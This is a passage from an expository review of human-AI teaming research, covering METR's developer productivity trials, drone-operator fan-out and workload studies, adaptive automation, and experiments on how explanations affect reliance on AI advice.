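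To find out where the time went, the researchers labelled screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds. With AI available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for the AI, and they also spent time writing instructions for it. They were idle somewhat more, and one said he went on Twitter while he waited.

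Suppose a set of tasks would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it. Reviewing and waiting would account for about 16 of the 119 minutes. That is less than the extra 19, so some of the extra time must have gone elsewhere, perhaps to writing instructions or to failed attempts. The figure for reviewing and waiting is approximate because it comes from only 44 recorded tasks.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes that Cursor's AI generated. If the reliability in the formula were 44% and undoing bad code took no time, the AI would save time only if checking took less than 44% of the time needed to write the code by hand. Accepted code also needed work. All the developers said they had to modify AI code, and 56% often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and solved the problem by hand.

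The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, which the formula helps explain. An expert takes less time to do the task by hand but may still have to read everything the machine writes. If a task takes ten minutes by hand and two to check, and mistakes take no time to undo, the machine must be right more than 20% of the time to save time. For an expert who can do the task in four minutes, the figure rises to 50% unless checking also gets faster. AI was more useful on unfamiliar work. One developer, using a programming feature for the first time, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI.

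### Why they kept using it

The developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down. Becker and colleagues think the developers overused it because they were too optimistic about it. If so, the optional help slowed them down because they did not notice how much time it took.

The developers could tell which tasks suited AI better, but they overestimated how much it would help in general. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most, but the less help they expected on a task, the more it slowed them down.

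Another possible explanation is that AI made the work easier. Some developers said working with it took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. A person might reasonably accept a slower tool that is less tiring, so the extra time would be a poor measure of harm. But easier work doesn't explain why the developers thought they had worked faster.

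The developers may also have done more work on each task when AI was available. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour they had expected the task to take, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and more lines do not necessarily mean more useful work. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks also showed less slowdown than the others, which is the opposite of what one would expect if extra work caused the slowdown.

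Lack of practice is harder to rule out as a cause of the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but the slowdown did not clearly shrink over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. One developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI. After publication, a second developer said he also had more than 50 hours, and adding his tasks reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show how extended practice affects speed.

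### What changed in 2026

The 2025 result describes a particular group of experts using tools that are now old. METR began a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks with newer AI tools. In February 2026, METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
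| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. They also share a selection problem that a larger sample would not fix. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had left out some tasks for the same reason. A drop in pay, from $150 to $50 an hour, probably made both the refusals and the omissions more common.

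Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide a large benefit from AI. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer leaves out the two long tasks to avoid doing them by hand, the trial will show no benefit. One participant described avoiding tasks almost exactly like these two.

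METR also found problems with the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others produced work of different quality with and without AI. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing developers and tasks. It estimated a speedup of about 20%, but it deliberately used assumptions that favoured a large benefit and did not present the figure as a best guess. This result and METR's own estimates indicate that the 19% slowdown does not describe current tools well, but they don't establish how large the benefit is.

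Surveying developers avoids having to make anyone work without AI. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported a survey asking how much AI had increased people's speed and the value of what they produced. METR treats surveys as a flawed but useful addition to other evidence, because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. The developers in the 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI made them faster or slower.

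METR is considering other designs, each with weaknesses. If researchers assigned each developer to work either always or never with AI, developers could not hold back the tasks that suited AI best, but even more of the people who rely on AI might refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same tasks would also stop developers from choosing which tasks to include, but the work would be less like their own. Neither design would remove the problem the colonoscopy study raised, that a fall in unaided skill can look like a benefit of AI.

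Newer tools have also made the time spent on a task harder to define. Some developers now work on one task while an AI agent works on another, and they told METR that they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. These developers lose little time waiting, but they still need to check every agent's work, and several agents may finish at once.

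## How mission complexity turns help into a burden

A developer who runs three AI agents can check only one agent's work at a time, so if all three finish together, two must wait. People who supervise several drones have the same problem, except that a drone keeps flying while it waits. Help that saves time on a quiet mission can therefore slow the operator down on a busy one.

### What makes a mission complex

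Experimenters can vary each of the four parts of mission complexity: number, pace, uncertainty and interdependence.

The number of vehicles each person supervises is the easiest part of mission complexity to vary. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) describes a 2004 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles. They did significantly worse with 16 than with 8 or 12, whether new targets arrived every four minutes or every two.

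Experimenters raise uncertainty by adding events the operator could not have planned for, such as a new threat on the route or a cancelled target. They raise interdependence by linking items so that, for example, delaying a drone's first attack also makes it late for its second. Interdependence can grow much faster than the number of items. Four drones form six pairs in which one drone might get in the other's way, while eight form 28.

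A mission's complexity is different from the workload it places on the operator. Keeping a drifting ball centred with a joystick is simple, but it can take nearly all of a person's attention. A good display can reduce the workload of a complex mission without changing the mission. Cummings and colleagues therefore separate actual from perceived complexity, and warn that it is not always clear whether a new display reduces the operator's difficulties or adds to them.

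### How many drones one person can supervise

Fan-out is an estimate of how many machines one person can supervise. It depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level. The formula is

FO = NT/IT + 1

An operator can supervise NT/IT + 1 drones, where NT (neglect time) is how long a drone can run unattended and IT (interaction time) is how long it then needs the operator's attention. While one drone runs unattended, the operator can deal with NT/IT others, and the 1 counts the first drone. If each drone can run alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can supervise six.

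An operator with six such drones would be busy every second, so six is the upper limit. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, staying below 70% would limit the operator to four drones.

The simple formula also assumes that every drone gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time (WT):

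FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. IT already includes the time a drone waits while the operator works out what to do with it.

Suppose the mission speeds up, so that each drone can run alone for only 50 seconds, and drones wait 15 seconds on average. Fan-out falls from 6 to about 2.4, since 50/(20 + 15) + 1 = 2.43. The shorter neglect time alone would have reduced it to 3.5.

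By the same formula, help raises capacity only if it increases neglect time by a larger factor than it increases the sum of interaction and waiting time. An autopilot might extend neglect time from 100 to 150 seconds but send messages that add 15 seconds to each interaction. Fan-out would then be 150/35 + 1, or about 5.3, so the operator could supervise fewer drones than before, even though each needed attention less often.

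The formula assumes that the drones are identical and independent of one another. Waiting time grows with the number of drones, so a waiting time measured with four drones will be too low for eight. Cummings and Mitchell offer their version as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a prediction.

A person may be able to manage more drones than the number at which the team performs best. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes a model that accounted for fuel, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. In that model, performance was best with two to four drones and became much worse beyond about five.

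### An experiment with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting time in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the operator watched the schedule, changed routes and, in most conditions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. In the busier session, the events came in groups of two or three within a minute.

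Each operator had one of four kinds of help:

- a text table of the schedule, with a column showing the next action due
- a coloured timeline of the same schedule
- the timeline with recommendations, which highlighted future periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested moving a target's deadline
- the timeline with an agent that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

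*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, compares the scores of four groups. With seven unexpected events, the groups did about equally well. With 13, scores generally fell, and the group given recommendations did significantly worse than the other three, including the group given only a table.

This comes close to showing that help made performance worse, but the table was also a small aid, because it told operators what to do next. Each group had only three people, and the overall effect of the kind of help was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The explanation is more convincing than the numbers alone because the recordings show what the operators did with the recommendations.

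Operators spent much of their time asking to move deadlines. Each request could be refused, and they had to wait five seconds for an answer before making another. Moving one deadline solved one conflict but sometimes created another. A busy period highlighted in the next five minutes was highly likely to occur, but one highlighted 10 to 15 minutes ahead was much less likely. Operators allowed for this when the session was quiet, but under pressure they treated all the predictions as equally likely. While they tried to perfect the future schedule, they neglected drones that needed attention immediately.

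Cummings and Mitchell found that in all four groups, most waiting happened because operators had not noticed a problem. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones waiting in a queue and 82 seconds for drones whose problem the operator was already working on. Their share of all waiting rose from 63% in the quieter session to 72% in the busier one. Including waiting time in the formula cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67% in the busier session. The 36% cut was for the group with the firing agent, so operators missed problems even with the most automated version.

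The 264-second figure may be too high. Cummings and Mitchell counted operators as unaware when a drone needed attention and the operators were not doing another task. They tracked activity through mouse clicks and computer records, so an operator who was reading the schedule or thinking could have been counted as unaware.

One overloaded operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep all four going, left one drone circling for almost five minutes and missed six targets. That operator eventually sent two drones home, but too late to save the mission. Ignoring part of the task can therefore be a sensible response to overload, but help that keeps drawing attention to every drone makes this harder.

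### Why help costs more on a complex mission

*Operators have less time to check.* In the four-drone experiment, headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and an operator who missed the message could destroy the target by mistake. This happened seven times in the busier sessions and once in the quieter ones. Each operator had about three chances to make the mistake in a busy session and two in a quiet one, so the rate rose from roughly 4% in quiet sessions to 19% in busy ones. Lack of time may explain the mistakes better than trust in the firing agent, though Cummings and Mitchell suspect that operators with the agent had become complacent. Operators with the table, who had to fire the weapons themselves, also made more of these mistakes than the two middle groups, and none of the differences between groups was significant.

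Requiring operators to approve every action doesn't guarantee that they check it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe tests by Dunlap (2006) in which operators approved or rejected attack plans for four, six or eight drones. The plans were usually correct, and operators came to accept them automatically. Under the higher levels of automation, the drones hit more things that were not targets.

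Advice becomes harder to verify as a mission grows more complex, because a recommendation that depends on 20 facts takes longer to check than one that depends on two. Designers can hide those facts behind a simpler display, but then the operator has less to check the advice against. Cummings and colleagues report that military personnel who matched missiles to missions found a detailed display too much work, but felt that a simpler graphical one showed too little for them to fully understand the problem.

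The crash of American Airlines flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how quickly an unchecked suggestion can do harm. The crew were running very late and had accepted an unfamiliar route to the airport. The captain typed the first letter of a navigation point into the flight computer and chose the first point it suggested, which was 132 miles away, and the aircraft began a wide turn. The crew realised that something was wrong, but not exactly what, and took over by hand. By then they were so far off course that they hit a mountain while turning back towards Cali. Four people survived. On an ordinary approach, a crew would have had more time to compare the suggestion with the chart.

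*More cases fall outside what the machine was built for.* Designers cannot test every combination of events, and the number of combinations grows with the number of items and the links between them. The scheduling aid in the four-drone experiment could find a conflict between two drones, but it could not tell which change was best for the whole mission. As the drones' schedules became more dependent on one another, a change that made sense for one part of the schedule would more often cause problems elsewhere.

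During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot radars could display false targets when several batteries operated close together. In automatic mode, operators had about 15 seconds to veto a launch, which Cummings and colleagues consider too short to identify false targets and establish whether an aircraft was friendly. Operating the batteries close together therefore made the system less reliable when its operators had little chance to correct it.

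*The machine itself interrupts more often.* During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators received hundreds of alarms and warnings in a very short time. They could not deal with all of the alarms, and concentrated on several wrong explanations while ignoring information that did not fit. Each alarm might have been useful alone, but alarms designed one at a time can all sound at once when one fault causes many others.

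An interruption takes up more time than the operator needs to read it, because the operator also has to recall what was happening before and work out what has changed. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate this time from the rest of the interaction. A poor alarm can divert the operator's attention even when it is silent. In the joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose aid gave many false alarms kept the ball centred less well than students with a perfect aid, even on trials with no alarm and no failure, evidently because they had started to watch the gauge themselves.

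Planning software can create a similar burden. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart note that such software is brittle, meaning it works poorly in situations its designers did not foresee, so people have to work closely with it. This collaboration could itself create a high workload. An agent that proposes a new plan whenever anything changes will send the most proposals when the mission is changing fastest.

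### When help is worth most

Much of the evidence suggests that operators should not work alone on complex missions, even though automated help can become a burden, because unaided people do worst on these missions.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people control up to four simulated drones by hand, with an agent that acted only after the operator approved, or with one that acted unless the operator vetoed it. According to Cummings and Mitchell, the agent that needed approval had significant advantages over manual control. It also gave the best performance of the three, although a follow-up study found no such difference. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that unreliable help lowered performance partly because operators trusted it less, especially when they had more drones to control.

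The agent that needed approval and the aid that gave recommendations both left the decision to the operator, yet the agent came out best in its experiment and the aid came out worst in its own. One likely reason is that approving an action can take the place of planning and carrying it out, while most of the recommendations in the four-drone experiment concerned problems that had not happened yet, so they gave operators extra work.

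Other results also favour automated help. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared studies of operators who controlled several vehicles and found that operators could handle more vehicles when more of the work was automated. The number ranged from one drone, when the operator had to navigate it, to 12 missiles that needed only occasional redirection. The comparison is loose, because the missions differed and most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable, but no operator could have flown 12 missiles by hand. The advising program for drone operators tested in 2025 is a more recent example of automation that helped. Location cues also save more searching when a display is crowded.

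Automated help can become more or less useful as a mission gets harder, depending on how quickly the operator, the machine and the checking each get worse. The break-even formula for yes-or-no advice can show how these combine. In this invented example, the operator accepts 80% of good corrections throughout.

| Situation | Operator alone | Machine alone | Bad advice accepted | Change from working alone |
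|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mission | 90% | 90% | 20% | +5.4 points |
| Complex mission, machine still accurate, hurried checks | 70% | 90% | 60% | +17.4 points |
| Complex mission, machine less accurate, careful checks | 70% | 60% | 20% | +8.8 points |
| Complex mission, machine less accurate, hurried checks | 70% | 60% | 60% | −2.4 points |

If the machine stays accurate, its help is worth three times as much on the complex mission as on the simple one, even though the operator checks its work badly. Careful checking can also make a mediocre machine useful. Help makes the team perform worse only when the machine becomes less accurate and the operator has no time to catch its mistakes, and the same events can easily cause both problems.

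The table leaves out the time that help takes, and that time matters more on a busy mission. This may be why the Illinois drone pilots did badly with a weak alarm only when they were busy, and why reliability made more difference under high workload in the studies that Wickens and Dixon pooled.

A designer therefore needs to know whether the cases that are hard for people are also hard for the machine. A dark, cluttered picture is hard for both a person and a target detector. Generative AI is less predictable because it can fail on tasks people find easy and succeed on ones they find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier.

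In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. Each diagram had three to seven boxes, joined in a line or with one complication such as a fork, and the harder ones had more boxes and less regular links. One, three or five of the ten attempts failed, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned $0.50.

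People bid $0.27 on average after seeing the tool fail once, $0.24 after three failures and $0.21 after five. Average bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy tasks ($0.23) and failures on hard ones ($0.25), although Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people more.

The average bid was only six cents lower after five failures than after one, a surprisingly small drop. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, each attempt would be worth $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, so they may also have considered their own chances of failing. Some may also have followed a sensible strategy that doesn't show up in the average, because someone who had seen the tool fail only on easy diagrams should bid less on those and more on hard ones.

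The experiment measured people's willingness to use the tool, not their performance with or without it, so it can't show that assistance made them perform worse. It does suggest that willingness to use a generative tool depends only weakly on its error rate, even when people have just watched it make every error. An operator on a busy mission sees the machine's mistakes less clearly than the participants did.

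### Switching help on only when the operator is busy

If help is most useful when workload is high, but too much of it makes people inattentive, a machine could take over a task when the operator is overloaded and give it back afterwards. Designers call this adaptive automation.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested whether switching between manual and automated control is harmful in itself. Twenty-four young adults used a joystick to keep a target centred while also watching four meters for faults and managing an aircraft's fuel. Eighteen of them did everything by hand for ten minutes, then had the computer take over one task for ten minutes, then did everything by hand for another ten. They went through this cycle four times. The other six had no automation.

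When the computer took over one task, people generally did better on the others. They kept the target centred better when the computer monitored the meters or managed the fuel, and responded faster to the meters when it did one of their other tasks. Fuel management also improved, but not significantly. Performance did not drop significantly when people took the automated task back. The benefit shrank with practice, which fits the idea that help is most useful when people find the work hard.

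These results are encouraging, but the computer took over tasks on a fixed schedule, not in response to workload. It was also nearly perfect at those tasks, and each group had only six people. The experiment shows that brief automation can help without lasting harm, but not that a machine can determine the right moment to take over or that an unreliable machine would help.

Cummings and colleagues discuss several ways to choose when to switch on automated help, each with a weakness. A designer can tie the switch to known events, such as the start of a bombing run, but this fails when something unexpected happens. A computer model of the operator can cover more situations but is expensive and difficult to build. Measuring the operator's performance often requires people to change how they work, and by the time performance has fallen, help may be too late.

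Physiological signals such as brain activity and heart rate can be measured continuously, but they are noisy and vary greatly between people. Cummings and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Wilson and Russell that used 43 such measurements to classify operators' states with more than 85% accuracy. That may still be too inaccurate for deciding when to switch on automated help. Suppose an operator is overloaded 10% of the time, and the classifier is right 85% of the time whether the operator is overloaded or not. In 100 minutes, it would correctly detect 8.5 minutes of overload and falsely report another 13.5. If help were on only when the classifier reported overload, it would be unnecessary for about 61% of the time it was on, and the operator would still go without it for 1.5 minutes of overload.

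An unnecessary switch may do little harm if the operator can see what the machine is doing. But if the operator doesn't notice the switch, the operator and the machine may both act on the same task, or neither may act on it. A switch triggered by high workload also comes when the operator is least able to notice it and check what the machine does next.

Regular changes in who does what might still keep people alert. In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues automated the meters for another 24 people, who had to step in when the automation missed a fault. For half, the automation caught the same share of faults throughout, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. People with the changing automation soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with the constant automation caught far fewer. Both groups had been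 good at monitoring the meters without automation.

Returning the task to the operator during quiet periods, such as for a few minutes every hour, would be a safer way to keep them alert than making the machine unreliable, and it would also give them practice. This schedule would not depend on detecting overload. For busy periods, the drone experiments support using an agent that takes over a whole task, preferably one where mistakes are easy to see and undo, rather than an aid that adds recommendations to what the operator already has to read. The switch should come before the work peaks, while the operator still has time to see what the agent has taken over.

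## Explanations that help the operator and explanations that mislead

An operator who can see which tasks an agent has taken over still needs to know whether the agent is doing them correctly. Designers often try to help by adding an explanation, such as a reason for each recommendation or an estimate of how likely it is to be correct.

An explanation can prevent a loss only if it lets the operator tell, case by case, when the machine is wrong. In the break-even formula for yes-or-no advice, it must lower b, the share of bad advice the operator accepts, without lowering a, the share of good advice accepted, so much that the benefit is lost. Suppose the drone detector printed "open tailgate" beside each vehicle it marked. The operator could look at the back of the vehicle and reject the mark if the tailgate was shut. A note that the detector was trained on 100,000 pictures might reassure the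 operator, but it would not help them reject a wrong mark.

Raising trust is a different aim. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that guides dependence but does not fully determine it, and people can trust a machine more without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose an explanation makes the operator accept more good advice and more bad advice, by the same d percentage points. If the machine is right in a share m of cases and the operator alone in a share h, the team's accuracy changes by

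d × m(1 − h) − d × h(1 − m) = d(m − h)

The explanation therefore helps if the machine is more accurate than the operator and hurts if it is less accurate. If an operator who is right 80% of the time accepts the machine's answers ten percentage points more often, accuracy rises by 1.5 points when the machine is right 95% of the time and falls by 1.5 points when it is right 65% of the time. This holds even if the two tend to fail on the same cases, because shared errors equally reduce the cases where only the machine is right and those where only the operator is right.

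*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explaining a single recommendation from explaining the whole model. An explanation of the whole model can still help with a single case if it describes conditions the operator can recognise. For example, knowing that a detector often fails in shadow helps an operator who can see that a vehicle is in shadow.

### Three levels of transparency

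Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, draw on a model that Chen and colleagues published in 2014, the situation-awareness-based transparency model. It sorts what an agent can show into three levels:

1. what the agent is doing now and what it is trying to achieve
2. the reasoning behind the action
3. what the agent expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.

An agent's recommended action, its reason, and the predicted outcome correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. For example, a route-planning agent might show "take the eastern road", then "because the main road is blocked", then "arrival ten minutes late, but the eastern road may also close".

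Wright and colleagues tested the effect of adding reasons to an automated agent's suggestions. Sixty people guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for hostile targets and answering messages. Over three missions, the agent suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, a second also saw a reason for each, and a third saw the reason and how old the information behind it was.

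| Average per person | Suggestion only | With a reason | With a reason and the age of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Time per decision | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |
| Trust in the agent (scale from 12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

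People who saw the agent's reasons accepted 19% of its wrong suggestions, compared with 54% for those who saw none, and still accepted 91% of its right ones. Neither decision time nor workload, measured by questionnaire and by eye tracking, differed significantly. Seeing the reasons probably helped because people could check the agent's reason for leaving the convoy's route against a commander's messages about activity along it.

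Adding the age of the information removed much of the benefit. A four-hour-old report may no longer be true, and Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity encouraged people to go along with the agent. Age is a clue to uncertainty, which belongs to the third level of the model, but people still had to work out for themselves how uncertain the suggestion was.

The group that made the fewest mistakes also trusted the agent least. A designer who chose among the three displays by how much people trusted the agent would have picked the one that showed the age of the information, and lost about one correct decision in 18.

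In a second experiment, the map also showed possible events on the suggested route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on how much bad advice people accepted, perhaps because they could already check the suggestions against the map. Neither experiment had a group that chose routes without the agent, so they can't show whether an agent that gave no reasons was worse than no agent.

### Explanations that take too long to use

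In the convoy simulation, giving people reasons did not slow them down or add to their workload. This may be because the clock stopped while they made each decision, whereas most complex missions continue while people decide.

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied explanations that people had to read while working. People worked with an agent to build an 89-part house in the video game Minecraft. The agent gathered and prepared materials but could not build. It came with no explanation, a short phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", or a decision tree, which is a diagram of the rules it used to choose its actions.

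In a first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. Both explanations helped them understand the agent's behaviour, and the tree also helped them predict its next action. If better awareness were enough to improve performance, people should have performed best with the tree.

When 30 other people built the house with the agent, the slower builders finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the tree did not speed them up. The faster builders took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the agent's guess about what they were doing as well as its own plan. Each tree had only four possible outcomes, so even a small diagram can take too long to read during a task.

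Paleja and colleagues suggest that expert players could already predict a cooperative agent well enough, so the explanations took up their attention without helping them much. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers divided people into 13 novices and 17 experts after seeing how fast they built the house alone, and even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

Paleja and colleagues used the solo builds to sort the players, not as an unaided baseline, and compared the agent with explanations only to the agent without them. Comparing the solo builds with the later ones would have favored the agent, because everyone built alone first and gained practice. The experiment therefore shows that explanations slowed experts down, but not that experts would have been faster without the agent.

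People nevertheless liked the tree. They rated the agent as more intelligent when they saw the tree than when they saw no explanation, although the agent ran the same program in both cases.

Experts may also ignore explanations. MeriTalk's *When the Stakes Are High, Will People Trust AI* reports on a US Army Research Laboratory game study in which players went against the AI's suggestions in two-thirds of their decisions. One version of the AI supported its suggestions with arguments, but these did not persuade players. Players who knew the game well used the AI less than newcomers did and performed significantly worse, so familiarity with a task is a poor guide to who can do without help.

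### Explanations that make wrong advice persuasive

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with an AI system that was about as accurate as the people it advised. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

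On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the highlighted words were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy.

On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The highlighting may have done this by encouraging people to stop reading too soon. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI highlights only the praise, a reader still has to read the rest to find the mistake, so the highlighting doesn't make checking any quicker.

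On the book reviews, by contrast, the explanations helped people do about 5% better on the cases the AI got wrong. Most of those mistakes were easy to see, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned from them to rely on the AI less.

The formula d(m − h) fits the overall result for beer. The AI was only two points more accurate than the workers, so ten extra points of acceptance would have raised accuracy by just 0.2 points. The formula may also explain why earlier research was more favourable. Bansal and colleagues list seven earlier studies with figures for people, AI and team. In all seven, people did better with an AI that explained itself than alone, but the AI alone did better still, so persuasion alone could have helped them. In one, people predicted others' income category with 65% accuracy, the AI with 75%, and the two together with 73%.

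The researchers also tried to make the explanations less one-sided by highlighting evidence for both answers, either always or only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their final accuracy did not improve. Doubting the AI's answer helps only if the operator can find a better one. Explanations written by a person instead of the AI did no better.

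On this task, showing people the AI's confidence seems to have given them most of the benefit that an explanation could. The AI was correct on 24 of the 25 beer reviews on which it was most confident (96%), and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who followed the AI on the first 25 and matched the unaided workers' average of 82% on the rest would be right 89% of the time, which is what the group with confidence figures achieved. That does not prove the group worked this way, and the reviews that were hard for the AI may have been harder for people too. The researchers had corrected the AI's confidence figures beforehand because the originals were a poor guide to its accuracy.

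Persuasive explanations might also reduce how much people learn. Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, tested two recommendation systems, one for films and one for a cooperation game, with more than 500 people each. Features that designers often use to raise trust, including explanations, could lead people to trust the system too much and learn less about the subject. Making the system less reliable reduced this problem, although errors alone also hindered learning. These results are only indirect evidence against the premise that operators given explanations stay as able as before, because learning less in one session is different from losing a skill.

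### Explanations that nobody can check

An explanation can also be wrong about the machine itself. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played well and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. They hoped to generate explanations such as "it went north to reach a part of the board it had not visited".

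Researchers tested such explanations by removing enemies from the game, moving the player, or marking parts of the board as already visited. If the agent had been looking for unvisited areas, it should have adapted, but its scores collapsed. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general strategy. The explanation would have sounded right to anyone watching, and an operator could have found the error only by changing the game and running it again.

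Explaining why an aid makes mistakes can lead people to trust it more than they should. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students used an automated aid to help decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might go wrong. That explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted. It gave the students a reason to excuse the aid's mistakes without helping them tell which slides it had got wrong.

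Explaining each action does not necessarily restore trust. *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) examined a robot that sometimes made mistakes. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), participants watched simulated soldiers and a small ground robot move through a training course. The robot always gave the reasons for its actions and their expected outcome, and in some trials it also showed the logic behind its decisions.

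Participants who saw the robot make a mistake trusted it less and rated it less reliable, however much of its reasoning they saw. Their ratings slowly recovered if the robot made no more mistakes, but their confidence in those ratings stayed lower for the rest of the trials. Showing more reasoning increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

A mistake is evidence that the robot is less reliable, so lower ratings afterward can be reasonable. They would be a problem if operators then rejected good advice, but these participants only watched, so the study did not measure how lower trust affects team performance. The study does suggest that designers should not expect explanations to compensate for poor reliability.

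### Explanations that make checking cheap

A useful explanation shortens the time needed to check the machine's work. In the earlier example of a ten-minute task with mistakes that take no time to undo, an explanation that cut the check from six minutes to two, including the time to read it, would lower the reliability needed to save time from 60% to 20%. Even an accurate explanation makes the machine less useful if it takes three minutes to read and saves only one minute of checking.

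Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Finding a way through a maze can take a long time, but following a line drawn through it takes seconds, and a line that crosses a wall is plainly wrong. A reference to the exact paragraph of a contract similarly makes an answer quick to check. But a written argument for an answer to a logic question may save no time, because the reader has to work through the logic to check it.

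Operators can also check the machine in advance by learning when it fails. Druce and colleagues tested this with people who had played the strategy game StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. They played a small custom version of the game and could choose when to let an AI agent help. The researchers had planted faults that made the agent perform poorly in about a third of the rounds. One fault appeared whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The agent then stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy.

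Participants played alone, then with the agent, and then again after studying explanations of its behaviour. The explanations came with replays and showed which features of the situation had led to each action. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of a significant improvement before the explanations, but afterwards participants understood the agent better and performed better. They used it when it was likely to do well, and some moved their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left so that the fault would not appear.

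This method avoids the problem that slowed the Minecraft experts, because people studied the explanations after a game instead of during one. They could also easily use what they learned, since a player can see at a glance where the enemy is and count the marines. But practice may account for some of the improvement, as the explanations came last. The faults also followed simple rules, and people will find it harder to learn when to expect a machine to fail if its failures have no clear pattern.

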